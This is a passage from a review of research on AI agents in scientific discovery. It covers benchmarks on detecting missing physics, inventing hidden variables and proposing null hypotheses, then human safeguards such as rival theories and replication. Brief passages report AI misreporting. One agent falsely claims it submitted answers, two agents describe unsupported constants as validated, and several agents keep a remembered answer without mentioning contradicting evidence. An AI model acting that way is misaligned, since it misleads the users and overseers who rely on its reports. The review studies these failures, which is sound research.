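The range from 0.80 to 1.75 has a width of log(1.75/0.80) = 0.34 and misses by log(0.80/0.70) = 0.058, so its score is 0.34 + 40 × 0.058 = 2.66. This scoring rule penalizes vague answers, but it penalizes confident wrong answers much more.

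The factor of 40 means that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its real 95% range. Raising the top of the range slightly always adds to the width, but if the truth lies above the range, it also reduces the penalty for missing by 40 times as much. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score as long as the truth has more than a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of lying above it. The same holds at the bottom, so the agent does best by leaving a 2.5% chance that the truth lies beyond each end.

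### Confident ranges around wrong values

Nine models each attempted every task three times at their default settings. The table covers the 38 tasks with missing physics. The last two columns show the typical error of the model's best guess and how far its range typically extended on either side of that guess.

| Model | Ranges containing the truth | Runs naming the missing physics | Error of best guess | Reach of range |
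|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 0.2% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 25% | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 14% | 19% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 3% | 17% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 14% | 18% | 3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 0% | 20% | 1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 0% | 17% | 1% |

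Seven of the nine models gave ranges that were much too narrow for their errors. The other two, Fable and Astra, gave ranges no wider than Opus's but succeeded because their best guesses were far closer to the truth.

The three Claude 5.5 models also did well on the controls, so blanket scepticism doesn't explain their success either. The other models did well on the controls too, with 88% to 100% of ranges containing the truth. The Claude 5.5 models had no trouble when the simulator's steps were too coarse, or when the task offered several simulators and one was right. But they failed when the task offered several and none was right. Only 15% to 30% of their ranges contained the truth in those tasks, though there were just three of them. The instructions for about half of the 93 tasks had asked for ranges that reflect "any inadequacy of the supplied model".

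The agents also had to predict one more measurement, with three times the permitted heating power and duration. In every run with missing physics, the measurement fell within the range that the current Claude models and Astra had stated. As with Chauhan's drag laws, agents that had the wrong physical values would have passed a test of predictions alone, which is expected from work on model discrepancy.

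### Staying accurate without an explanation

Naming the missing physics helped less than one might expect. Astra's ranges contained the truth 82% of the time when Astra did not name it, compared with 77% for Opus when Opus did. When Astra named it, all of its ranges contained the truth. The difference between the agents was clearest on the side heat loss tasks, where Astra named the missing physics in 1 of 33 runs and Opus in none, but Astra's ranges contained the truth 85% of the time and Opus's 35%.

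Astra stayed accurate by measuring under conditions where the incomplete simulator is nearly right. Suppose conductivity is 0.70 at room temperature and rises by 0.01 per degree of heating. An experiment that warms the plate by 40 degrees on average will give a conductivity of about 1.10, and one that warms it by 2 degrees will give about 0.72. An agent that heats gently therefore gets close to the room-temperature value even if it doesn't know that conductivity changes with temperature. Similarly, a short experiment ends before much heat escapes through the sides. For the glued joint, Astra placed thermometers inside the plate and measured the conductivity on either side of the joint.

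Two of the ranges in the scoring example are real answers to one practice task in which conductivity rose with temperature. Astra added experiments with gentle heating and reported 0.68 to 0.72. Opus heated the plate hard every time and reported 0.80 to 1.75. Extending a straight line through Opus's own two results back to zero heating would have given 0.71.

In 96% of its runs with missing physics, Astra based its final answer on a single data set, which the simulator typically fitted to within 1.4 times the noise. Opus more often combined data from several experiments, and its final fit typically missed by 21 times the noise. The tool's output showed that the fit was poor, but Opus still reported narrow ranges.

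Astra's accuracy does not prove that it recognized the simulator was incomplete, because an agent that always heated gently out of habit would also get good results on some of these tasks. Fable gives better evidence of recognition, because it both measured well and named the cause in 89% of runs. Two language models, Opus and Astra, judged whether an agent had named the cause, blind to which agent had written each conclusion. They agreed 98% of the time, but nobody checked their verdicts against human ones.

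### Asking for humility, and allowing more thought

Weston and colleagues then gave the three Claude 5.5 models hints. In one, they explained that the fitting tool's ranges assume a correct simulator, and advised the agent to estimate the possible error and widen its ranges accordingly. This had almost no effect. The share of ranges containing the true value rose from 62% to 63% for Opus and from 49% to 50% for Haiku 5.5, and stayed at 56% for Sonnet 5.5.

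Another hint described Astra's strategy of finding conditions in which the simulator is accurate. Opus and Sonnet then used gentle heating in nearly every run, and their typical error fell by more than half. Their ranges also narrowed, so they still missed the true value about as often. With the hint, both models nearly solved the tasks in which conductivity changes with temperature, where 98% of their ranges contained the true value. The hint did not help with side heat loss, which calls for short experiments more than gentle ones. Advice about where to measure seems to be much more useful than advice about honesty, but it works only for the kinds of gap it fits.

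More reasoning had a much larger effect on the Claude 5.5 models. At its maximum setting, Opus named the missing physics in 93% of runs, up from 35% at its default setting, and 93% of its ranges contained the true value, up from 62%. It wrote about 76,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, up from 3,500. Unlike Astra, it rarely heated the plate gently, but it became much better at choosing which of its data to trust.

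Long reasoning isn't enough. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per run by default, but only 38% of its ranges contained the true value. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse did not measurably improve at their highest effort settings. At maximum effort, Opus used up its budget without submitting an answer in 33 of 198 runs, and in 16 of those it falsely stated that it had submitted one.

The study covers one kind of physics, uses only simulated samples, and has no human results for comparison. All four missing effects are well known to specialists, so they were probably in the models' training data. Fable's 89% therefore measures how often it recognized a familiar omission, and is little evidence of how it would react to an effect that nobody has described.

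### Blaming the wrong thing

Agents don't always have a tool that shows when the evidence contradicts their model. *InquiTree* (2026) sometimes gave agents plausible but false results, and many models could distinguish these from true results only about half the time, no better than guessing. They could do worse in the middle of an investigation than when they saw the result on its own, perhaps because a false result is easy to accept when it fits the investigation so far.

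An agent that notices a misfit can still misidentify the cause. In *Unsatz*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) gave nine agents 80 simulated systems to investigate. The agents wrote their own models as small programs, and a fitting tool found the best values for the coefficients. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash all first wrote programs without the lines connecting the experimental settings to the model, so their predictions did not depend on the settings. Fable tested the connection on a tiny example, found the mistake and fixed it. Kimi decided the fitting tool was faulty, and DeepSeek substituted a formula it had worked out by hand. Kimi and DeepSeek both submitted constants they described as validated.

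Fable uses a check familiar to experimenters, testing a simple case with a known answer. If that case also fails, the fault is probably in the setup. Without such a test, an agent can always protect its theory by blaming the equipment.

The opposite mistake was common in the same study. Some systems had channels that carried only noise or a distorted copy of another signal, and the instructions included a warning that such channels might exist. Of 127 final models for these systems, 115 still included predictions for at least one such channel. In one set of models, DeepSeek used all the hidden variables to reproduce a delayed copy of a signal, leaving none for the hidden resources that drove the system.

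### Changing the conclusion for the worse

Agents in *Unsatz* revised their models readily, but often made them worse. In 235 of the 510 runs with more than one submission, the final model predicted new experiments less accurately than an earlier one had. During the investigation, the only score the agents saw was the error on data they had already collected, and a revision can lower that error while making predictions of new experiments worse.

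DeepSeek's model of two interacting populations is an extreme case. From the first version to the last, its error on the collected data fell by 76%, but its error on new experiments rose from 0.29 to 126. DeepSeek had replaced a term that limited one population with a term that let it grow without bound once it passed a certain size. The population never exceeded that size under the same conditions in the agent's experiments, so the data did not contradict the change.

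Ríos-García and colleagues counted how often agents revise, and by that measure DeepSeek's change would be a success. Ji and colleagues recommend testing a new model under conditions where it could fail, rather than those it was fitted to.

### Noticing and answering as before

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested what agents do when the evidence for a familiar answer disappears. They took 18 biology questions that could be answered from a set of single-cell measurements. For each question, they made one version of the data without the decisive evidence and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. In one run, they had deleted from the data the gene that identifies a certain cell type. The agent noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

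When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence supported a different answer, they gave that answer in 61% of runs and kept the original in 30%.

Some of this behavior is defensible. The questions were multiple-choice, so an agent with no evidence still had to pick an answer. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, agents kept the original answer less than half as often. A scientist might also reasonably doubt a single data set that contradicts well-established biology. But an honest report would include the contradiction, and in most of the runs where agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned it.

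Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently read the data, and had most likely not followed it before because they remembered a different answer. Favoring memory over data is a serious weakness in a system meant to find gaps in accepted theories, since the evidence for a gap will usually contradict what the model learned from the literature.

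*Into the Unknown* (2026) describes an inspection of 64 research submissions from nine agents working on open problems. Some agents recognized that they had not met a task requirement and wrote up the shortfall when they could have kept working. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, acknowledged that its scientific objectives were unmet and wrote the paper anyway. Reporting the shortfall is at least honest, and a reader can act on it. Other agents accepted a result as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence.

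### Defending a claim against one's own data

An agent that treats other people's claims critically can still be careless with its own. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to tell muons from electrons using the arrival times of the light these particles produce in a simulated detector. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models, the agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted. Eulig calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism".

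In three of the Opus runs, the agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons. Each agent measured the share of an event's light that arrived in the first quarter or so of its total duration. At a distance of 10 meters, that share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. But an electron event contained about eight times as much light, so a few stray late arrivals stretched its total duration, and nearly all the other light fell in the first quarter. In a fixed window of one nanosecond after the first arrival, the share was higher for muons, at 37% compared with 17% for electrons. None of the three agents made that comparison, although they had the data for it.

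Eulig also gave five agents partly false background information. All five rejected the false part because their data contradicted it. One then chose a different measure and justified it by claiming that muon light spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own figure at 10 meters was 6.73 nanoseconds. This agent would therefore have received full marks on a test of whether agents reject a planted false claim.

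Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to make a prediction about a setting that the agent did not use to support it, then checking that prediction. This caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required a comparison with a measure already known to work, which nobody would have in a new field. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, and was the only person to classify them. The study shows that the failure happens, but it has too few runs to show how often.

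### What has improved between generations

Models seem to have improved considerably since Ríos-García and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best reviser in that study, is one of the weaker models on the heated plate. When the simulator's steps were too coarse, 37% of its ranges contained the true value, compared with 100% for all three Claude 5.5 models. The improvement was smaller when the simulator was missing physics, with 39% for Sonnet 4.5 and 49% to 62% for the Claude 5.5 models at default settings. Only the Claude 5.5 models could close most of the remaining gap by reasoning for longer, and Fable 5.2 closed it without being told to.

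Agents have therefore become much better at diagnosing a flawed model, at least for known kinds of flaw. They have not clearly become better at following evidence that contradicts a remembered answer, and a model that knows more biology has more remembered answers to fall back on. Zhang and Li counted how often an agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it pointed to a different answer. The older and smaller Haiku 4.5 did all three in 56% of cases, Opus 5.5 in 35% and Sonnet 5 in 31%. Part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer without mentioning that evidence was missing. Under a stricter count that required agents to mention this, they all scored between 17% and 28%, and Haiku still did not fall behind the stronger models.

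The performance of the best models also depends on how much computing they can use. At its lowest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 wrote about 2,800 tokens per run on the heated plate instead of 21,000. It named the missing physics in 45% of runs instead of 89%, and 80% of its ranges contained the true value instead of 99%.

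## Whether AI systems can propose the missing idea

An agent that knows its model is wrong still needs a better one. In the heated-plate case, the best agents could name the missing physics partly because specialists had described it long ago. When the missing idea is new, someone has to come up with it.

### Knowing that something is missing

Some of the simulated systems that Ji and colleagues built contain hidden variables, such as a nutrient that feeds a population but that no instrument records. For a price, an agent could read the value of one hidden variable at one moment. Requests for a variable that didn't exist returned nothing, so an agent could find out exactly how many there were. In 162 investigations of 18 such systems, 69 final models had the right number of hidden variables. Only 8 of those 69 (12%) predicted new experiments well enough to pass, the same rate as for models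 with the wrong number (11 of 93, or 12%). The agents had much more trouble describing how the hidden variables behaved than finding out what was missing. When four agents repeated the investigations with every hidden variable recorded openly, they still failed 55 times out of 72.

Agents often failed because they lacked the right idea, even when they had collected enough data. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems in the full benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved between 17 and 24. Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations to the data from all 490 failed investigations, leaving only the coefficients open. The fitted equations passed in 55% of cases, so in those cases the agent had enough evidence. Swapping equations and data between agents gave a similar result. On systems that Astra had solved, its equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to data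 from agents that had failed. The failed agents' equations passed in 11 of 197 cases when fitted to Astra's data.

An agent that can't think of a better theory may blame the instrument for a result that conflicts with its current one, even if its reasoning is correct. Suppose a reading is so far from the prediction that noise would produce it once in ten million tries. The agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the instrument is faulty, and a faulty instrument would give such a reading one time in ten. Bayes' rule then makes a fault about 1,000 times as probable as noise, so the agent keeps its theory. If the agent also considers a new theory with a prior of 1% that gives the reading a probability of one half, the probability of the new theory rises to about 98% and that of a fault falls to about 2%.

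### People used to choose the variables

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that programs built to make scientific discoveries had skipped the hardest step, because their designers had already chosen how to describe the problem. Battleday and Gershman (2024) restate this argument in *Artificial intelligence for science* by separating an "easy problem" from a "hard problem". The easy problem is to find the best answer once somebody has specified the inputs, the outputs and a way to score them, however much engineering that takes. The hard problem is to work out what a theory should explain and what constraints it should meet.

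One example is STAHLp, a 1986 program that "discovered" oxygen. It started from two statements. The first, from the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, was that mercury consists of mercury calx (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston. The second, from Joseph Priestley's experiments, was that the calx consists of mercury and a colorless gas. Together they imply that the calx contains itself, plus phlogiston and the gas. The program traced this contradiction to its source and repaired it by adding the gas to the mercury side of the first statement.

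Before Antoine Lavoisier, though, most chemists in continental Europe did not think air took part in chemical reactions, and chemists did not routinely measure it. Many experiments also failed to show that metals other than lead gain weight when heated. Lavoisier had to decide that air belonged in chemistry, find ways to measure it, and work out which observations mattered. STAHLp's designers already knew the outcome of this work when they chose its two statements.

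AI Feynman, a more recent program, looks for a formula that fits a table of measurements. Given the force between two objects, their masses and positions, and the gravitational constant, it recovers Newton's law. But whoever chose those columns had already assumed that nothing else affects the force, and the data come from conditions where Newton's law works, so no search of that table could have led to general relativity. Battleday and Gershman make a similar point about AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its designers chose to predict the shape and set aside the older question of how the protein folds into it.

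These examples show that the programs' successes are not evidence that machines can solve the hard problem. Battleday and Gershman went further and judged that the algorithms of 2024 could not solve it. Newer tests leave more of the problem to the agent. In *Unsatz*, the agent decides how many variables exist, which are hidden and how they interact. Astra solved 39 of the 64 systems without randomness, while nine statistical and neural-network methods together solved 14. A machine can therefore choose variables, at least when it writes its models in a language that people have designed to contain every correct answer.

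### Hidden particles and extra dimensions

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds whose laws deliberately differ from ours. In each of up to 16 rounds, an agent releases particles and receives noisy records of their motion. It then submits a short explanation of the law and a program that predicts the motion. The instructions don't reveal the form of the force or whether anything is hidden. An agent passes if its squared prediction error is below 10% of the variance of the motion and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 from a language model that applies an expert's grading guide.

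The strongest of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% when it had five attempts at each. GPT-5.5 passed 36% in five attempts, although its typical prediction error was only about a fifth of Opus's. Opus averaged 0.61 on explanation and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.59, too close to separate the two models. But Opus's explanations kept improving as it ran more experiments, while GPT-5.5's hardly improved after four rounds, even though its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its numbers.

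Both models did worst where they had to infer something hidden, such as an extra dimension that changes how a force weakens with distance. In one world, 10 invisible particles pull on everything alongside 20 visible ones. Neither model proposed an unseen source in any run. Le Verrier faced the same kind of problem with Uranus and proposed an unseen planet.

Opus made the visible particles stronger instead, which can fit distant measurements almost as well. If all 30 particles pull equally hard and are mixed together, multiplying the strength of the 20 visible ones by 1.5 has nearly the same effect at a distance as adding the ten hidden ones. Only a probe close to a hidden particle would show the difference. In one run Opus had such a measurement, an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could produce, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In a world with three hidden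 types of particle, Opus twice inferred from the data that the particles differed, then discarded the finding as overfitting. In the same world, four of GPT-5.5's fits in a row stalled at the same large error, and it never tried a different kind of law.

Wiemann and colleagues had Opus classify 50 failed runs by their main cause. The most common cause, in 15 runs, was that the agent did not consider the right kind of law. The counts are rough because they rely on Opus's judgment, including of its own failures.

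Better record-keeping helps AI systems pass more of these worlds, but it may not help them propose the missing ideas. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* tested its record-keeping scaffold, EPICOMPASS, on the 11 public worlds. With three attempts at each world, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed four with the scaffold and two without it. The scaffold reduced its prediction error by 90%, but its average explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

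### Keeping several causal models

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a more structured way to change its theory. A structural causal model lists the variables in a system, shows which ones directly affect which, and gives an equation for each effect. EvoSCM keeps several of these models at once, six in most of the tests. The agent picks an experiment for which the models predict different results. It then describes in words what the failed predictions have in common and uses that description to edit the models. It can adjust a number, change an equation, or add or remove a causal link or a hidden variable. It keeps an edited model only if that model also accounts for the earlier results.

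In one world the force fades unusually fast with distance. The agent began with a force proportional to 1/r, which was too strong at medium range. In round 30 it added a factor that weakens the force there, and in round 59 it corrected the remaining errors at very short range.

The next table collects the results on these worlds. "Rerun" marks the standard agent as Zhao and colleagues ran it for comparison.

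| Model | Agent | Attempts per world | Worlds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 5 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 5 | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard, rerun | 5 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | EvoSCM | 5 | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 5 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard, rerun | 5 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | EvoSCM | 5 | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Standard, public worlds | 3 | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | EPICOMPASS, public worlds | 3 | 36.4% |

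The two sets of figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 don't match, so it is safest to compare results only within a study. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the gains are large and come from more than one part of the method. GPT-5.5's average explanation score was 75% with the full method, compared with 52% for the standard agent. The score fell to 63% when the agent was limited to one causal model at a time, 48% when it wrote its hypotheses as ordinary text, and 47% when it chose experiments at random.

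People still wrote the list of possible edits, which includes "add a hidden variable". That gives the agent a reminder that Opus apparently needed. EvoSCM is also biased toward small edits. This is sensible in general, but it would favor making the visible particles stronger over adding hidden ones until the evidence ruled out the stronger particles. All the tests took place in simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

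Another result from Zhao and colleagues shows that using an idea is much easier than coming up with it. The small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed none of the worlds on its own, but it passed 63.6% of them when they gave it causal models that GPT-5.6-Sol had developed.

### When nobody sets the question

All these agents had been told there was a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 12 models explore a simulated room with balls and boxes without telling them this. The models could push and throw things and build their own instruments for up to 100 turns. In each of 14 scenes, one law of physics was different. In one, two balls rise together whenever they come close. A fifteenth scene followed ordinary physics.

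A discovery counted only if the agent's report stated the altered law correctly and its experiments supported every claim in the report. GPT-6 Astra met this standard in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. One of those 11, Claude Opus 5, stated the right law in 16.7% of runs, nearly as often as Astra (19.0%), but every one of its reports also contained claims that its experiments didn't support.

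In one scene, a steady force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object briefly switches the force off. Astra was holding a blue ball, ready for a collision test, when the red ball started to move by itself. It abandoned the test, measured the delay, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

When Yang and colleagues told Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue for each scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. So Astra had missed some laws because it failed to ask the right question, but it still missed most of them even with the clues. Raising the limit to 500 turns made no difference, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. Taking away its ability to build instruments cut the rate to 4.8%.

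The ordinary scene tests for the opposite error, which is claiming a strange new law where there is none. An agent that claimed one in every scene would look like a good discoverer in the other 14. The judge, another language model, rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this scene for false discoveries or unsupported explanations. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a gray tile had less friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push. None of Astra's reports on this scene failed.

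### The hypothesis that nothing is going on

Some missing ideas need no new concept. For almost any claimed effect, a scientist can propose that it doesn't exist. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, looked for substantive null hypotheses, in which a researcher predicts that an effect others might expect is absent. These differ from the routine "no difference" assumption in a significance test. From each of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, the team extracted the puzzle, the background and the hypotheses. They then gave 26 language models the puzzle and background and asked for hypotheses.

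A text classifier found that authors proposed substantive nulls in only 0.8% of papers, but every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the 26 models did. Neither giving the models the paper's introduction nor letting them search the web closed the gap. Some of the difference may come from preliminary results that the authors had and the models didn't. Bao and colleagues suspect the training data is a cause, because scientists publish far more about effects they found than about those they didn't.

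A missing null hypothesis can lead to premature closure. Suppose a drug has no effect on blood pressure, but a system considers only the hypotheses that the drug raises it or lowers it. With enough data, the system will probably become nearly certain of a wrong answer. Someone would have the same problem judging a fair coin with only two models, which put the chance of heads at 0.6 and 0.4. If 10,000 tosses gave 5,050 heads, the 0.6 model would fit better than the 0.4 model, but the missing fair-coin model would make that result roughly 10⁸⁰ times as probable as the 0.6 model does. A missing null can also hide a conceptual advance. Darwin, for example, missed the idea that a parent's features play *no* part in causing the child's.

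A designer could make a system add "no effect" to every list, which would prevent the false certainty in the drug example. Bao and colleagues doubt that prompting alone will produce useful null hypotheses, because these depend on knowing which effects a field expects and why one of them might be absent.

They also measured how varied the hypotheses were. The 19 models that answer without a reasoning step produced hypotheses similar to one another's. The seven reasoning models produced hypotheses as varied as the human authors', which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use many AI searchers. But the measure is based on how similar the texts are, and hypotheses with very different texts can still share an omission, as the reasoning models' did in leaving out the nulls.

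### Refining old frameworks or finding new ones

People who expect AI to stay within existing frameworks can cite most of these failures as evidence. Battleday and Gershman argue that scientists alternate between solving a problem and reformulating it, whereas for most AI systems people formulate the problem once, in advance. Bao and colleagues write that systems drawing only on published literature are largely limited to recombining it, and that systems that can gather new evidence are better able to go beyond it.

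He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, are more hopeful. They think current models generate ideas well enough, and that the main obstacle is poor feedback during the search. In their test, an agent that tracked what was new and where it hadn't yet looked found a hidden law in one of Wiemann and colleagues' worlds, while agents that only tried to improve their fit did not. EvoSCM's poor results with random experiments also fit this view. But they limit their claim to search within a stated problem and exclude "the abductive act of changing what counts as the problem", so they don't contradict Battleday and Gershman on the hard problem.

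The speed of improvement is a better argument for optimism. With the same standard agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, passed 4.5% of worlds, and GPT-5.5, released in April, passed 36.4%. Astra made few discoveries in the simulated room, but it made them without being told there was anything to discover, which is part of what Battleday and Gershman said machines could not do.

The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a new concept. The physicist Hideki Yukawa had already described the fading force that the EvoSCM agent worked out in a 1935 paper, and hidden matter is a standard idea in astronomy. An agent that solves these worlds has recognized that a known idea applies somewhere unexpected. Much human discovery is like that too. Le Verrier already had the concept of a planet, and Einstein could use geometry that Riemann had developed decades earlier. When Opus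 missed the hidden particles, it failed to apply an idea it almost certainly knew, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could invent one. The rapid gains since then are equally weak evidence, because they reflect the same skill.

These benchmarks can't settle the question, because their hidden laws combine concepts that people already have, whether a person, a computer program or another language model combined them. Experts could judge an AI system's ideas instead, but they have their own biases. In Bao and colleagues' survey of 6,749 scientists, 5,259 gave usable ratings of AI hypotheses based on their own papers. The perceived probability of a hypothesis affected their willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as strongly as its perceived novelty, and they preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Language models are no better at judging novelty. Two of them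 rated the AI hypotheses as clearly more novel than the scientists' own, and no model's ratings closely matched the experts'. If a machine did propose the equivalent of Lavoisier's decision to treat air as a chemical substance, scientists choosing which of its ideas to test might well reject it as improbable.

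## Safeguards in human science and whether they transfer

A scientist who rejects a good idea as improbable does limited damage if someone else pursues it, repeats the disputed experiment, or later takes over the field. Scientific communities have customs that make these corrections more likely. Designers can imitate those customs by running several AI agents instead of one, or by having one agent review another. Whether this works depends largely on how different the agents really are.

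### Pursuing rival theories in parallel

In 1890 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin advised scientists to keep several working hypotheses in mind. He thought that a scientist with a single theory becomes attached to it, as a parent does to a child, and starts to look for facts that suit it. A century later the philosopher Philip Kitcher applied a similar idea to whole communities of scientists. Suppose ten scientists can each work on approach A or approach B, and A has a 70% chance of being the right one while B has a 30% chance. Each scientist working on the right approach has a 30% chance of making it succeed.

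| Scientists on A | Scientists on B | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 68% |
| 8 | 2 | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 85% |

Scientists who each back the approach more likely to succeed will all choose A, but the community does best if four of them work on B. Dividing the work this way helps only with approaches that somebody has already thought of.

Good communication can end such a division of labor too early. Zollman (2007) showed this with a simulation, which *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains using doctors and two drugs. Drug A works half the time. Drug B is new and works either slightly more or slightly less often, and the doctors don't know which. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that B is better, and prescribes B only if that belief is above 0.5. After each round, the doctors use Bayes' rule to update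 their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Only patients who take B provide new information, so if B is better but every doctor switches to A, the community will never find out.

In Zollman's simulations, drug B works 50.1% of the time. Suppose a doctor gives it to 1,000 patients and only 480 recover. The chance of a result at least that bad is about one in ten. A doctor who was 52% confident that B is the better drug is now 48% confident, and stops using it. If all the doctors see all the results, this unlucky one lowers everyone's confidence at once. If each doctor shares results only with two neighbors in a ring, most never see it and may keep testing B. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities were more likely to settle on the better drug, but took longer.

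When Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with other settings, poor communication helped only when learning was difficult, with few researchers, small batches of data and nearly equal drugs. If B worked 60% of the time, a batch of 1,000 patients would practically never make it look worse than A, and poor communication would only slow everyone down. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that anything that keeps researchers working on rival theories can also delay agreement on a correct one.

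Experiments with people have had mixed results on whether groups do better when their members are less connected. *Collective minds* describes one in which groups of six tried to discover virtual chemical compounds. Groups that worked in pairs and swapped members twice got further than groups that worked all together. But when Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a hidden landscape for high payoffs, the better-connected groups did better. Mason and Watts thought this was because people copied their neighbors only partly, which preserved some variety.

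He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, repeated the search with 16 copies of an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose a point on a grid and saw its own payoff and those of three neighbors. Without instructions on where to start, the agents tended to choose the center of the grid, and the shape of the network made no significant difference. Adding one sentence telling them to choose their first point at random raised the payoff by more than three times the difference between networks. With random starts, better-connected groups also did significantly better, as human groups had. Restricting communication can't preserve variety among agents that all begin with the same guess.

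Complete isolation also has drawbacks. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports a test in which agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. A full team that shared its best version and a list of dead ends lowered the model's error score from 0.998 to 0.9777, while six isolated agents lowered it only to 0.9833. The isolated agents also ran fewer experiments, 50 compared with 71, so isolation may not explain the whole difference.

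A compromise is to let agents explore separately and then pool their findings. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), this kind of schedule gives AI groups a benefit already seen in human groups. *Agora* (2026) notes that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that use language models to evolve programs, keep separate "island" populations to maintain variety. Agents left to organize themselves may not do this. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents choosing which peers to work with often kept choosing the same one. When the peers differed only in their context, this worked worse than choosing at random, while explicit guidance on exploring brought large gains.

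### Rewards for overturning accepted results

Kitcher argued that ambition can create the division of labor a community needs. In the example above, suppose that everyone working on the successful approach shares the credit equally. With all ten scientists on A, each can expect 6.8% of the credit, but one who moves to B alone can expect 9%. A second scientist also gains by moving, but a third does not. If the scientists care only about credit, eight therefore end up on A and two on B, which gives them an 81% chance of success. A designer can assign six agents to A and four to B without giving them any ambition, but has to guess how promising each approach is.

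Science rewards people who overturn accepted results, but sometimes very late. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which crystallographers believed no crystal could have. His colleagues were hostile for years, and he received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery. Researchers' more immediate incentives can discourage dissent. In a survey at a Texas cancer center, 31.4% of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers reported having felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis even though their data did not support it.

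The simplest equivalent for an AI agent is an instruction to be original, and it doesn't work very well. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 research ideas from five agent designs running on five language models. Each agent received five published papers and had to propose something new. Tang and Yang converted the ideas into points in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, then measured how far the ideas were from the starting papers and from one another.

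| Source of ideas | Distance from the starting papers | Distance from one another |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.410 | 0.599 |
| All AI agents | 0.322 | 0.554 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.382 | 0.541 |

The instructions for Agent Laboratory, one of the five designs, called for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas differed most from the starting papers but were also the most similar to one another, so the agents seem to have departed from the literature in similar ways. Some of the similarity may only reflect a shared writing style, and four of the five language models were small.

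Rewarding a theory for its predictions is more promising than rewarding it for sounding new. Ma and colleagues' evidence ratio rewards predictions, but it can only be applied to changes that have already been proposed.

### Replication with different instruments

Scientists repeat one another's experiments mainly to catch false results, of which there are many. *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research* reports that a team at the drug company Bayer could replicate only 25% of 67 published studies. Scientists at Amgen, another drug company, could replicate 6 of 53 cancer studies, and the studies that failed to replicate had been cited more than those that did.

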